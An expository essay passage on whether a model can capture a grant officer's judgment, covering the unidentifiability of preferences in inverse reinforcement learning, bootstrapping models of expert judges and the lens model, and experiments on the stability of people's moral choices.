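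There is also a sense in which the trained model is itself a formula. It turns an application into numbers, does a very long calculation with fixed weights, and produces an answer. If McDowell is right that no formula captures the officer's outlook, the model will eventually give an answer that the officer finds plainly wrong. (Cases of this sort also trouble the much simpler statistical models of expert judges.)

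But a calculation with billions of weights is very different from the codes McDowell had in mind. Most philosophers agree that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other respect. If so, there is in principle a function from complete descriptions of cases to correct verdicts. Particularists and generalists both accept this, but neither side calls the function a principle, because it would be an enormous list full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing. A model of the officer approximates part of a similar function for the officer's own verdicts, and McDowell's argument gives no reason to think the approximation must be poor for ordinary applications.

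How well the model works depends on whether the cases it treats as similar are the ones the officer finds similar. Harman and Kulkarni mention methods that classify a new case by looking at its nearest neighbours among the old ones. Such a program needs no general rule about grants, but it needs a measure of nearness to determine, for example, whether a choir whose treasurer has died is more like a library with flooded papers or a choir that never got round to an audit. People in the officer's position would mostly agree on the answer. A language model has absorbed much of this shared sense of similarity from human writing, and tests on held-out decisions can show how closely the model's sense matches the officer's on familiar kinds of application.

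A test of this kind would miss another case McDowell imagines, in which someone reaches 1000 and writes 1002 and 1004 as we expect, but feels dissociated, as if habit had taken over from reason. The numbers are correct, but the person no longer sees them as the right way to go on. An officer might turn down risky projects in the same detached way, and the refusals would look just like those of an officer who believed in them.

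### Splitting behaviour into values and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this possibility into mathematics. They work on inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer someone's goals from their behaviour. They describe a person using three things:

- The policy, π, gives the action the person takes in every situation.
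- The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, which represents how far it serves the person's values.
- The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It includes all of the person's intelligence, habits and biases.

The person's behaviour is the result of applying the planner to the reward function:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer knows the policy perfectly. In the officer's case, the observer would know the decision on every possible application, including those for 120,000 euros. The quus problem then disappears, and it no longer matters whether the officer's judgment follows a rule that can be stated. The observer only has to split the behaviour into values and planning.

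Their first theorem is that, for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p produces π from R. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Then p(R) = π for every R, so the officer's behaviour rules out no values.

The table gives three accounts of a hypothetical officer who always rejects risky projects. Each corresponds to a pair of planner and reward function that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate.

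| Account of the officer | Value of refusing a risky project | Value of funding it | How the officer chooses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse to risk and competent | 1 | 0 | takes the higher value | refuse |
| Drawn to risk and perverse | −1 | 0 | takes the lower value | refuse |
| Indifferent and habitual | 0 | 0 | refuses regardless of value | refuse |

The construction works for any behaviour. For the competent officer, we give the value 1 to whatever the officer does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest value. For the perverse officer, we reverse the values, and the planner picks the action with the lowest. For the indifferent officer, all values are 0, and the planner follows a list of what the officer does in each situation.

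The three accounts disagree about mistakes. The competent officer never makes one, the indifferent officer can't make one because they don't care about the outcome, and the perverse officer gets every decision wrong. None of these accounts is very believable. A colleague might offer a fourth, in which the officer wants ambitious projects to succeed but has overestimated the risks ever since a theatre that the foundation funded went bankrupt. The refusals would be the same under this account, but some would be mistakes and others sound.

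### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations doesn't get rid of bizarre hypotheses here, although it is the usual way to do so and works against quus. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Applying a planner to a reward function produces a policy, so any pair that explains the officer's behaviour also contains a description of that policy. The pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy alone. Each of the three degenerate pairs adds only a few lines to that shortest description. For the indifferent officer, those lines amount to "set all values to zero and follow this list". All three pairs are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.

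Believable accounts are probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of one person would have to specify how strongly such an anchor affects them and why it might affect their price for chocolate more than their price for wine, along with similar details for every other bias. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that these details add to the length, and they support this with informal arguments. One is that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about which behaviour is rational, so an account of someone's biases seems to contain information that isn't in the behaviour.

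Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't tell an explanation from its opposite. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The two minus signs cancel and add almost nothing to the length of the program. Even if the believable account of the officer were the shortest, an account with exactly the opposite values would be almost as short.

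Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the believable account has a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and prove their result only for languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. The specially designed language wouldn't support the simplicity argument, because its designer would already need to know which account to favour. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count a program's running time, and find that the degenerate pairs still do well.

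### What the theorem allows and what it blocks

The theorem does not prevent a model from copying an officer's decisions. All three officers refuse the same projects, so a model that predicts refusal is right about each of them. If a foundation only wants a model to handle routine applications as the officer would, it does not need a theory of the officer's values.

A record of the officer's decisions is not enough if the foundation wants the model to improve on the officer. Suppose the board asks for a model that decides as the officer would without the officer's mistakes, and so follows the officer's purified preferences. If the officer is averse to risk and competent, the model should keep refusing risky projects. If the officer is drawn to risk but perverse, choosing the opposite of what they want, the model should fund those projects. If the officer is indifferent to risk, the model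 can do either. The board can't tell which case is true from the officer's behaviour, however much of it the foundation records.

The same difficulty arises when a model has to reason from the officer's values to a case the record doesn't cover. Suppose an insurer offers to repay most of any grant that fails. An officer who refused risky projects for fear of losing money might now fund some of them, whereas an officer who refused out of habit would probably keep refusing them.

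Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how badly a proxy could do. They define its regret as the difference between the value of the best possible policy and the value of the proxy, both measured by the person's true reward function. An earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues shows that for every policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Since behaviour rules out no reward functions, the person's true one could be the one that gives the proxy this much regret. This is the worst case, and anyone willing to assume that the perverse officer is unlikely can expect a proxy to do much better.

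People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which values are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. We still need these assumptions if we ask the officer. If the officer says "I hate to see money wasted", that statement is also behaviour, and we can infer the officer's values from it only if we assume that the officer is sincere and has some self-knowledge. We usually have good reason to assume both, but that reason comes from our general understanding of people.

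Evidence from inside a person's head could also help. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, either because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and has concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but if we could see that her decision depended on the odds given by the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. This supports Dietrich and List's view that there can be a fact about someone's preferences that their choices don't settle. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, we would still have to know which process in Alice's brain represents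 the odds and which represents Bob's confidence.

### Which assumptions are enough

Other researchers have worked out how much an observer can learn by assuming something about the planner. The strongest common assumption is that the person always acts optimally, but even this leaves some ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016) note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone who values everything equally could behave in any way and still be acting optimally. Doubling all of a person's values also leaves their best choices unchanged, but this is harmless because it doesn't alter which options the person prefers. An observer can remove the rest of the ambiguity by watching an optimal person in enough different environments. This doesn't help with a person whose rationality is unknown, since a planner that ignores values can fit their behaviour in every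 environment.

A more realistic assumption is that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually choose the better option and choose worse ones less often the worse they are. In the standard version, the odds of choosing one action over another depend on the difference in their total value, Q, which includes later consequences:

log(probability of a ÷ probability of b) = Q(a) − Q(b)

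If the officer funds a certain kind of project three times out of four, the difference between how good funding and not funding seemed is log 3, or about 1.1. The lapses are now useful, because their frequency shows how large that difference is.

Total value still mixes what the officer wants with what the officer believes will happen and how much the officer cares about the future. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the unknowns for a case with 10 possible situations and 3 possible actions. An observer who knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation has 20 independent numbers, but the person's values, beliefs and patience together involve 321. If the observer already knows the person's beliefs and patience, and the value of one action in each situation, there are as many unknowns left as observed numbers, and the observer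 can calculate the remaining values.

Observing the person under different conditions can replace some of this knowledge. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that if a person is noisily rational in a known way, an observer can recover their values, up to a constant, from their behaviour in two sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of patience. A foundation might compare the officer's decisions from years when failed projects had to repay their grants with decisions from years when they didn't. The comparison would be informative only if the officer's values and style of deciding had stayed the same.

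Real people depart from noisy rationality in systematic ways. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how far a person can depart from each standard model of behaviour before an observer relying on that model draws false conclusions about the person's values. Their paper *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) deals with impatience, and its result is discouraging for anyone hoping to correct for it.

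For example, suppose the officer gives next year's benefits half the weight of this year's. A quick project is worth 1 to the officer, all of it this year. The officer's choices show that a slow project has a total value of 0.8. That could be a benefit of 0.8 this year, or one of 1.6 next year, since half of 1.6 is 0.8. Now suppose the foundation wants to know what the officer would choose if they were more patient and gave next year's benefits 90 per cent of the weight of this year's. The slow project is still worth 0.8 if its benefit comes this year, but 1.44 if it comes next year. The patient officer would choose the quick project in the first case and the slow one in the second, and the actual officer's choices don't show which case is correct. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises very generally when the model is supposed to discount the future differently from the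 person it learned from. So even an observer who knows exactly how impatient the officer is may be unable to work out what the officer would do without that impatience.

Most earlier methods treat a person's policy as fixed, but an officer in their first year is still finding out which groups spend money well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption and tries to infer what people value while they are still learning how to get it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers people who learn in a biased way, for example by giving more weight to good news than to bad. An observer can be unable to tell a biased person in one environment from an unbiased person in another with rescaled rewards. An officer who keeps funding choirs may be ignoring the choirs' failures, or choirs may really do better than the observer thinks. The paper therefore argues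 for intervening. For example, a foundation could show the officer a balanced set of reports on past choir grants and see whether the officer's decisions change.

An experiment like this can show that good news influences the officer more than bad news, but somebody still has to decide whether that is a bias. The officer seems the natural person to ask, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgments of their own rationality are unstable too. They cite a study by Slovic and Tversky, who asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, then argued for one of the answers, and some participants changed their minds. Even the order of the questions can change what people report about their values. If the officer marked which old refusals were mistaken, the marks would be better evidence of the officer's values than the refusals alone, but the builder should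 also record how the officer was asked.

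## Statistical models of expert judges

Researchers have fitted formulas to people's judgments for about a century. They have mostly avoided the problem of hidden values by choosing judgments that can be checked against outcomes. A statistician fits a weighted sum to an expert's predictions, then uses the outcomes to see whether the expert or the formula predicted better.

A formula can closely match a judge's ratings and still perform poorly at the judge's task. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes an early example. In a study published in 1917, experts rated 500 ears of corn, and a researcher named Hughes worked out a formula for a typical expert. The formula closely matched the experts' ratings but was only weakly related to the actual yield, partly because the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear.

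In the 1960s, psychologists began to find that a formula could also do the task better than the judge it came from. A bootstrapping model is a statistical model fitted to a judge's own past judgments and then used in the judge's place. The name suggests that judges can lift themselves by their own bootstraps, since nobody uses the outcomes to build the formula. (Statisticians also use "bootstrapping" for an unrelated way of resampling data.)

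### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

The best-known experiment, Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), used data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected on 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis and had taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, which gave each patient a profile of 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the profiles and rated each one on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced the ratings.

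Goldberg then measured validity, the correlation between the ratings and the actual diagnoses. The average psychologist's validity was 0.28 and the average model's was 0.31. The difference is small, but 25 of the 29 models had higher validity than the psychologist they were based on, and no psychologist beat their model by more than about 0.01. This was surprising because clinicians believed that the meaning of a profile depended on the pattern of its scores, which a weighted sum ignores.

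The models also did well on new cases. When Goldberg fitted them to half of the profiles and tested them on the other half, they won 86 per cent of the comparisons. They won 79 per cent when fitted to only 123 profiles, and 72 per cent when fitted to 86. By this standard, the foundation officer's 500 decisions would be plenty for a formula with about a dozen inputs.

Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each profile. The average had a validity of 0.35, better than the typical model, but a model fitted to the average had a validity of only 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled out most of the psychologists' lapses, so the model had little left to remove.

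### Why a model can beat its judge

The lens model equation makes this explanation precise. Psychologists call the pieces of information that a judge sees, such as the 11 scores, cues. The equation compares two weighted sums of the same cues, one fitted to the outcomes and one fitted to the judge:

judge's validity = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

All four terms are correlations:

- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It shows how predictable the outcomes are from the cues.
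- Rs is the correlation between the judge's judgments and the weighted sum that best predicts those. Researchers often call it the judge's consistency.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge weights the cues in much the same way as the best formula for the outcomes.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge tends to rate a case above the judge's own formula when the outcome is also better than the cues suggested.

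A bootstrapping model always follows its own formula, so its Rs is 1 and the second half of the equation disappears:

model's validity = G × Re

Suppose the officer predicts how well each project will do, and the foundation later measures the results. Let G be 0.8, Re 0.6 and Rs 0.75. The model's validity is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If C is 0, the officer's validity is 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.36. In that case, the officer's departures from the formula don't help predict results, as would happen if they all came from tiredness, haste and misread budgets. The model predicts better than the officer because it leaves out this inconsistency.

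If C is 0.3, the second half of the equation adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 0.16, and the officer's validity rises to about 0.52. The officer then predicts better than the model, because some of the officer's departures from it reflect real knowledge about the projects, which the model leaves out along with the noise. The two are equally valid when C is about 0.23.

In Goldberg's study, the average values were 0.68 for G, 0.46 for Re, 0.77 for Rs and 0.08 for C. With the other three values unchanged, C would have had to be about 0.13 for the psychologists to be as accurate as their models. The psychologists knew something that the formulas left out, but not enough to make up for their lapses.

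Calling Rs "consistency" is a little misleading, because a judge who perfectly follows a rule too complicated for a weighted sum to reproduce will also have a low Rs. Goldberg says that for many clinical tasks, a formula predicts a judge's ratings about as well as the judge's own reliability allows. As with a normalised accuracy of 1, this doesn't make the formula a perfect copy. Suppose Rs is 0.75, and the officer's scores for the same applications on two occasions also correlate 0.75. The formula then accounts for 0.75², or 56 per cent, of the variation in the officer's scores. If lapses are independent from one occasion to the next, they account for another 25 per cent. The remaining 19 per cent comes from the officer's settled way of deciding and would recur if the officer scored the applications again, but the formula leaves it out along with the lapses.

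### How much models gain

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined the lens model equation with results from many studies and concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Later reviews broadly support this conclusion, although the gain varies a lot and may be close to zero for experts.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), the largest of these reviews, covers 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' average validity was 0.55 and the models' was 0.64. The review calculated the models' figure from the equation instead of testing every model on new cases, which may slightly overstate it. The models' average gain over the judges was 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts. Experts also had a much higher C (0.17 against 0.03), so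 what their models left out was more useful for predicting the outcomes. In general, models gained most when the outcomes were predictable from the cues and the judges were inconsistent.

Most of those tasks took place in laboratories, and many let people learn as they went. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out studies with feedback or learning and kept 52 tasks from 35 studies that were closer to real decisions. The models did better than the judges on 42 of the tasks. The table shows the average gain in validity from replacing judges with their models.

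| Field | All judges | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.00 | 0.01 | one task only |
| Business | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Education | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Psychology | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Other | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| All fields | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The measured gain from using models is much larger in psychology than in medicine, mostly because the psychology studies included more novices. One study of eight students, with gains of 0.73 and 0.67 on two of its tasks, accounts for much of the psychology figure. Among experts, the gain is between 0.00 and 0.04 in every field, and the margins of error all include zero. Kaufmann and Wittmann find no clear difference between fields.

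Kaufmann and Wittmann also made a second estimate that corrects for measurement error and other flaws in the studies. This raises the overall gain to 0.23, and the gain is now larger for experts (0.22) than for novices (0.17). They consider the corrected figures more accurate, but these figures come from a smaller set of studies, and anyone who uses a model has to work with imperfect measurements. Only one study in the review, on weather forecasting, compared experts and novices on the same tasks, and the models brought no gain on any of its four tasks. Together, the reviews give good evidence that a formula rarely does much worse than the judge it came from, but they leave it unclear how much a skilled expert has to gain.

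A foundation might want a model most when it moves into a new area, such as another country, where it has no results to learn from. *Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this problem. The researchers asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate the average high temperature in each month for three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. Half of the participants could first look at the temperature curve of an American city of their choice. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for each city and used the curve in place of the estimates.

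Smoothing reduced the average error by 0.75 degrees Fahrenheit for people without the American curve, whose average error was 16.1 degrees, and by 0.63 degrees for those with it, whose average error was 12.7. It helped most with the southern cities and had no clear effect for the American ones. This suggests that people's estimates contain more removable noise where they know less. But the participants weren't experts, and the researchers fitted each curve to the same 12 estimates it replaced, so this was a weaker test than Goldberg's. Smoothing also doesn't correct systematic errors. If someone forgets that July is winter in Sydney, their smoothed curve will still show a hot July.

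### Whether the model has captured the judge

The usual explanation for these gains is that the formula captures the judge's policy and applies it consistently. Dawes pointed out in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that this explanation needs a further test. If the judge's own weights matter, a model that uses them should do better than one with weights from another source.

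Dawes calls a weighted sum improper if its weights are not the ones that best predict the outcome. Bootstrapping models and models that weight every cue equally are both improper. Dawes and Corrigan also tried random weights. For each of five tasks, they put the cues on a common scale, made each cue count in the right direction, and drew 10,000 random sets of weights. The table gives the average validities.

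| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
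| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better on every task. The bootstrapping models may therefore have beaten the judges simply because they were weighted sums with sensible cues. People still have to choose the cues and know which way each one points, and Dawes argues that experts are good at this but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did.

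Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues usually give similar results. If two cues are unrelated, a sum that counts the first twice as much as the second correlates 0.80 with a sum that does the reverse. Suppose one officer cares twice as much about the need in a district as about an applicant's track record, and another cares twice as much about track record. Their scores will still mostly agree. If both kinds of score predict a project's success equally well, a model's accuracy in predicting success can't show which officer it resembles.

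Comparing the model with the person's own decisions is a better test of fidelity. Armstrong reports a study by Dawes of 384 applicants to a doctoral programme in psychology at the University of Oregon. A formula fitted to the admissions committee's decisions correlated 0.78 with them. The committee admitted nobody whom the formula ranked in the bottom 55 per cent, so the formula could have made over half of the rejections without changing any result. But with a correlation of 0.78, the formula and the committee could still have disagreed often about the stronger applicants, whom a committee finds hard to choose between.

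The statistician's choices can also affect whether a model beats the expert. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 companies would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. The officers were right 74 per cent of the time and their models 72 per cent, and 77 per cent of the officers beat their models. Goldberg noticed that a few companies had extreme ratios, rescaled the numbers, and refitted the models. This time 72 per cent of the models beat their officers. The officers' judgments were the same in both analyses, so the first models had failed partly because of how Libby coded the ratios.

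### The broken leg

A person may also know something important that the record never contained, which Meehl called a broken-leg cue. In Armstrong's example, a formula built from past races may rate a horse highly, but anyone who sees that it has a broken leg knows not to bet on it. Similarly, the officer may hear that the repair workshop's landlord has just sold the building. If neither the application nor any earlier file mentions such a sale, a model built from them will recommend the usual half grant.

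In the lens model equation, this kind of knowledge raises C. But validity is an average over many cases, so something that happens once in 200 applications barely affects it, even if the foundation would lose 40,000 euros by missing it. Armstrong says that no researchers have found broken legs to be a serious problem in practice. This is weak reassurance, because most of the studies gave the judges written profiles containing little beyond the cues in the formula, so they had few chances to notice a broken leg. Karelaia and Hogarth found that when judges had to work out the cues for themselves, C rose from 0.03 to 0.13 and the models' advantage fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

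People can also mistake ordinary cases for broken-leg cases. In the temperature experiment, Hardy and colleagues compared the American curves that participants chose with the estimates they made after seeing them. For other American cities, the participants' changes made the predictions worse. For cities in the Southern Hemisphere, the changes had little effect overall, but the tenth of participants who knew most about weather greatly improved on the curves. Many of them presumably knew that the seasons are reversed there, which nobody could have learned from the American curves. Even these participants made the predictions for American cities slightly worse.

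Armstrong suggests using the model until something substantial changes, then overriding it. This is sensible, but someone has to watch for changes. Dawes warns that exceptions can be unfair. An admissions officer who makes an exception for a low-scoring applicant with a special talent also turns away a higher-scoring one, who may have an equally impressive talent that nobody checked for. An officer who overrides the model because of the workshop's landlord should also ask about the other applicants' buildings.

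### Judgments without a right answer

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks with an external right answer, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a bankruptcy. Nobody can calculate G, Re or C without such an answer, and Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies that lacked one. Only four of the 52 tasks in Kaufmann and Wittmann's review had what they call a subjective criterion. Even these four compared the judge's judgment with somebody else's, such as one physician's rating of how ill a patient was. Their average gain was 0.03, with a margin of error from −0.19 to 0.25.

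Goldberg nevertheless meant bootstrapping for situations where nobody has outcome data, and argued that a result found where outcomes are known should carry over to them. Camerer goes further and says that one can apply the method "blindly" where outcome information is missing or vague. This is a reasonable bet when the outcome exists but is unknown. In Goldberg's example, a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre has to judge which callers are in danger, and each caller either will or won't attempt suicide, whether or not the centre ever finds out.

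Some of the officer's judgments can be checked against an outcome, such as whether a group spends its grant honestly. But whether a choir or a repair workshop would serve a town better may have no answer independent of what people value. The argument for bootstrapping then loses its main support, because no outcome can show that the officer's departures from the formula were worthless. Dawes's advice to choose sensible cues and add them up doesn't settle the matter either, because people may disagree about which way a cue should count. The officer and the colleague, for example, disagreed about whether a lack of audited accounts should count against a small group.

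Dawes does describe one dispute about values in which a weighted sum helped. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. The policymakers told two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, that they cared about how well a bullet stops an attacker, how badly it injures people, and how much it endangers bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each point. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones. The bullet chosen this way stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council and the other parties accepted it. The formula wasn't a model of anyone's past decisions. It succeeded because the people involved agreed to it and because it identified a bullet that was better than the old one in every respect they cared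 about.

A bootstrapping model can also make a bad policy more effective by applying it consistently. In a study of interviews with 26,197 Israeli conscripts, the models did slightly worse than the interviewers at predicting disciplinary offences, with a validity of 0.216 against 0.230. Armstrong thinks this was partly because the interviewers favoured independent-minded recruits, although independence has no obvious connection with discipline, and the models repeated this mistake every time. Armstrong also notes that academic reviewers tend to be biased against surprising findings, so researchers with such findings have a better chance if the reviewers are inconsistent. Similarly, the officer might sometimes overlook a careful group's lack of audited accounts, whereas a model would always count it against the group.

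The foundation can still calculate Rs for the officer without any right answers, since Rs depends only on the applications and the decisions. A low value would mean that the officer often departs from the formula, but the foundation could not tell from it whether the departures came from lapses, a subtler policy or knowledge from outside the file. Giving the officer some of the applications twice would help identify the lapses, since people sometimes change their answers, even to moral questions.

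## What happens when people are asked the same question again

People rarely decide the same grant application twice, so researchers who want to know how often people change their answers have to repeat the questions. In two experiments on moral choices, researchers asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive a donated kidney, then repeated some of the pairs in later sessions.

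### The kidney experiments

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second. They invited each person to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each session. Many people dropped out, so the results come from the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers. Six pairs appeared in every session. To make these pairs harder to recognise, the researchers swapped the patients' positions on the screen and shuffled the order of the facts about each patient.

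Three of the six pairs were easy, and people gave the same answer to them at least 99 per cent of the time. The other three were meant to be hard. In one, participants chose between a patient who would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years, and a patient who would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Their choices split 53 to 47, but on average each person gave their own more common answer 86 per cent of the time.

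The other 14 per cent is their response instability, which is how often a person departs from their usual answer to a repeated question. Boerstler and colleagues put it at about 10–18 per cent for controversial pairs. Average instability ranged from 10 to 14 per cent across the four pairs that divided people most. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to a repeated pair.

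Close calls seem to explain more of the changed answers than carelessness does. The researchers fitted a weighted sum to each person's choices, much as a statistician would for the foundation officer, and used it to score both patients in each pair. The closer the two scores, the more often the person changed their answer. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause because, when a window in the second study asked people to confirm each choice, they went back on fewer than 2 per cent of occasions. They also took longer over their unusual answers. For the pair described above, these took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the usual answers.

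In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with eight facts about each patient, including past violent crimes and drinking. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. Average response instability ranged from 6 to 20 per cent across pairs, and was lowest when nearly all the facts favoured the same patient.

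These figures somewhat understate how unstable the least stable people are. Someone who came to three sessions saw each repeated pair six times. If they had chosen by tossing a coin, their more common choice would still have made up about 66 per cent of their answers to each pair on average, so their measured instability would be 34 per cent instead of 50.

### Whether the way of deciding changes too

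People can change an answer to a close call without changing how they weigh the facts. To look for changes in the weighing, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers from each session. They then had the models from two sessions decide the same 10,000 random pairs, and measured how far the models agreed beyond chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

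If two models each pick the left-hand patient half the time, they will agree on 50 per cent of pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, they score 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and identical models score 1. Scores were lower for sessions further apart in time, so the models drifted, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so two models of the same person would differ a little even if the person had not changed. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating people who always applied a fixed list of rules, such as preferring the patient who had waited longer. In the second study, models from different sessions agreed on 89 per cent of all possible pairs for a simulated person, but on only 80 per cent for a real person. Models of two different people agreed on 73 per cent.

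Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 89 and 80 per cent as evidence that people change how they decide. But their simulated people never had lapses, and random lapses would make a real person's models differ more between sessions even if the person's way of deciding stayed the same. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from people changing how they decide. The comparison between people is also uneven, because those models used all of each person's sessions and so contained less noise.

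Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median on both kinds of stability, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important fact |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but used more facts at the start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Changed little and used many facts throughout |
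| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many facts throughout, but shifted the weights between them |

People with stable answers seem to have simplified their decisions as they went along, while those with unstable answers kept considering many facts. For the 153 people in the last row, the weights also varied. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have treated each case separately or answered partly at random.

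When the researchers trained a small neural network on some of each person's answers and tested it on the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for those 153 people than for the 147 who were stable in both ways. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but that model made more errors in every group. For the 153, models trained on one session also tended to become less accurate as they predicted answers further into the future.

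### Self-agreement is not an upper limit

A model that always gives a person's usual answer can predict them better than they agree with themselves, which is why normalised accuracy can exceed 1. For someone who gives their usual answer to a hard pair 86 per cent of the time, with each departure independent of the others, self-agreement is:

0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.74 + 0.02 = 0.76

The model is right 86 per cent of the time. It does better because the person's earlier answer may itself have been a departure, whereas the model's never is. If s is the share of usual answers, the model's advantage is:

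s − [s² + (1 − s)²] = (2s − 1)(1 − s)

For any s between 0.5 and 1, the model is right more often than the person agrees with themselves. The gap is largest when s is 0.75, where the model is right 75 per cent of the time and the person agrees with themselves 62.5 per cent of the time.

Self-agreement is therefore a benchmark that measures how accurately we could predict a person's answer by looking up what they said last time. In this example, the upper limit on accuracy is 86 per cent, unless some departures from earlier answers are predictable, like the officer's harshness on Fridays.

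The calculation works for one person but not for a group's average. Suppose half of a group always give their usual answer and the other half give it 72 per cent of the time. On average, people in the group give their usual answer 86 per cent of the time, but their average self-agreement is 80 per cent, not the 76 per cent the calculation would give. Real groups are mixed in this way. On each hard pair in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, roughly a quarter to two-fifths of people never changed their answer, while a few split almost evenly. To find out how often people agree with themselves, researchers therefore have to compare the repeated answers directly.

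### Preferences that form in the answering

Some answers depend on how the question is put, so we can't always assume, as we have so far, that people have a usual answer that they sometimes miss. *Evaluation Scale or Output Format* describes a classic example in which one gamble offers a 28 in 36 chance of $10 and another a 3 in 36 chance of $100. Most people choose the first, but when asked to price each gamble, most price the second higher. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Reversals can occur more than half the time with gambles designed to produce them, according to *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*.

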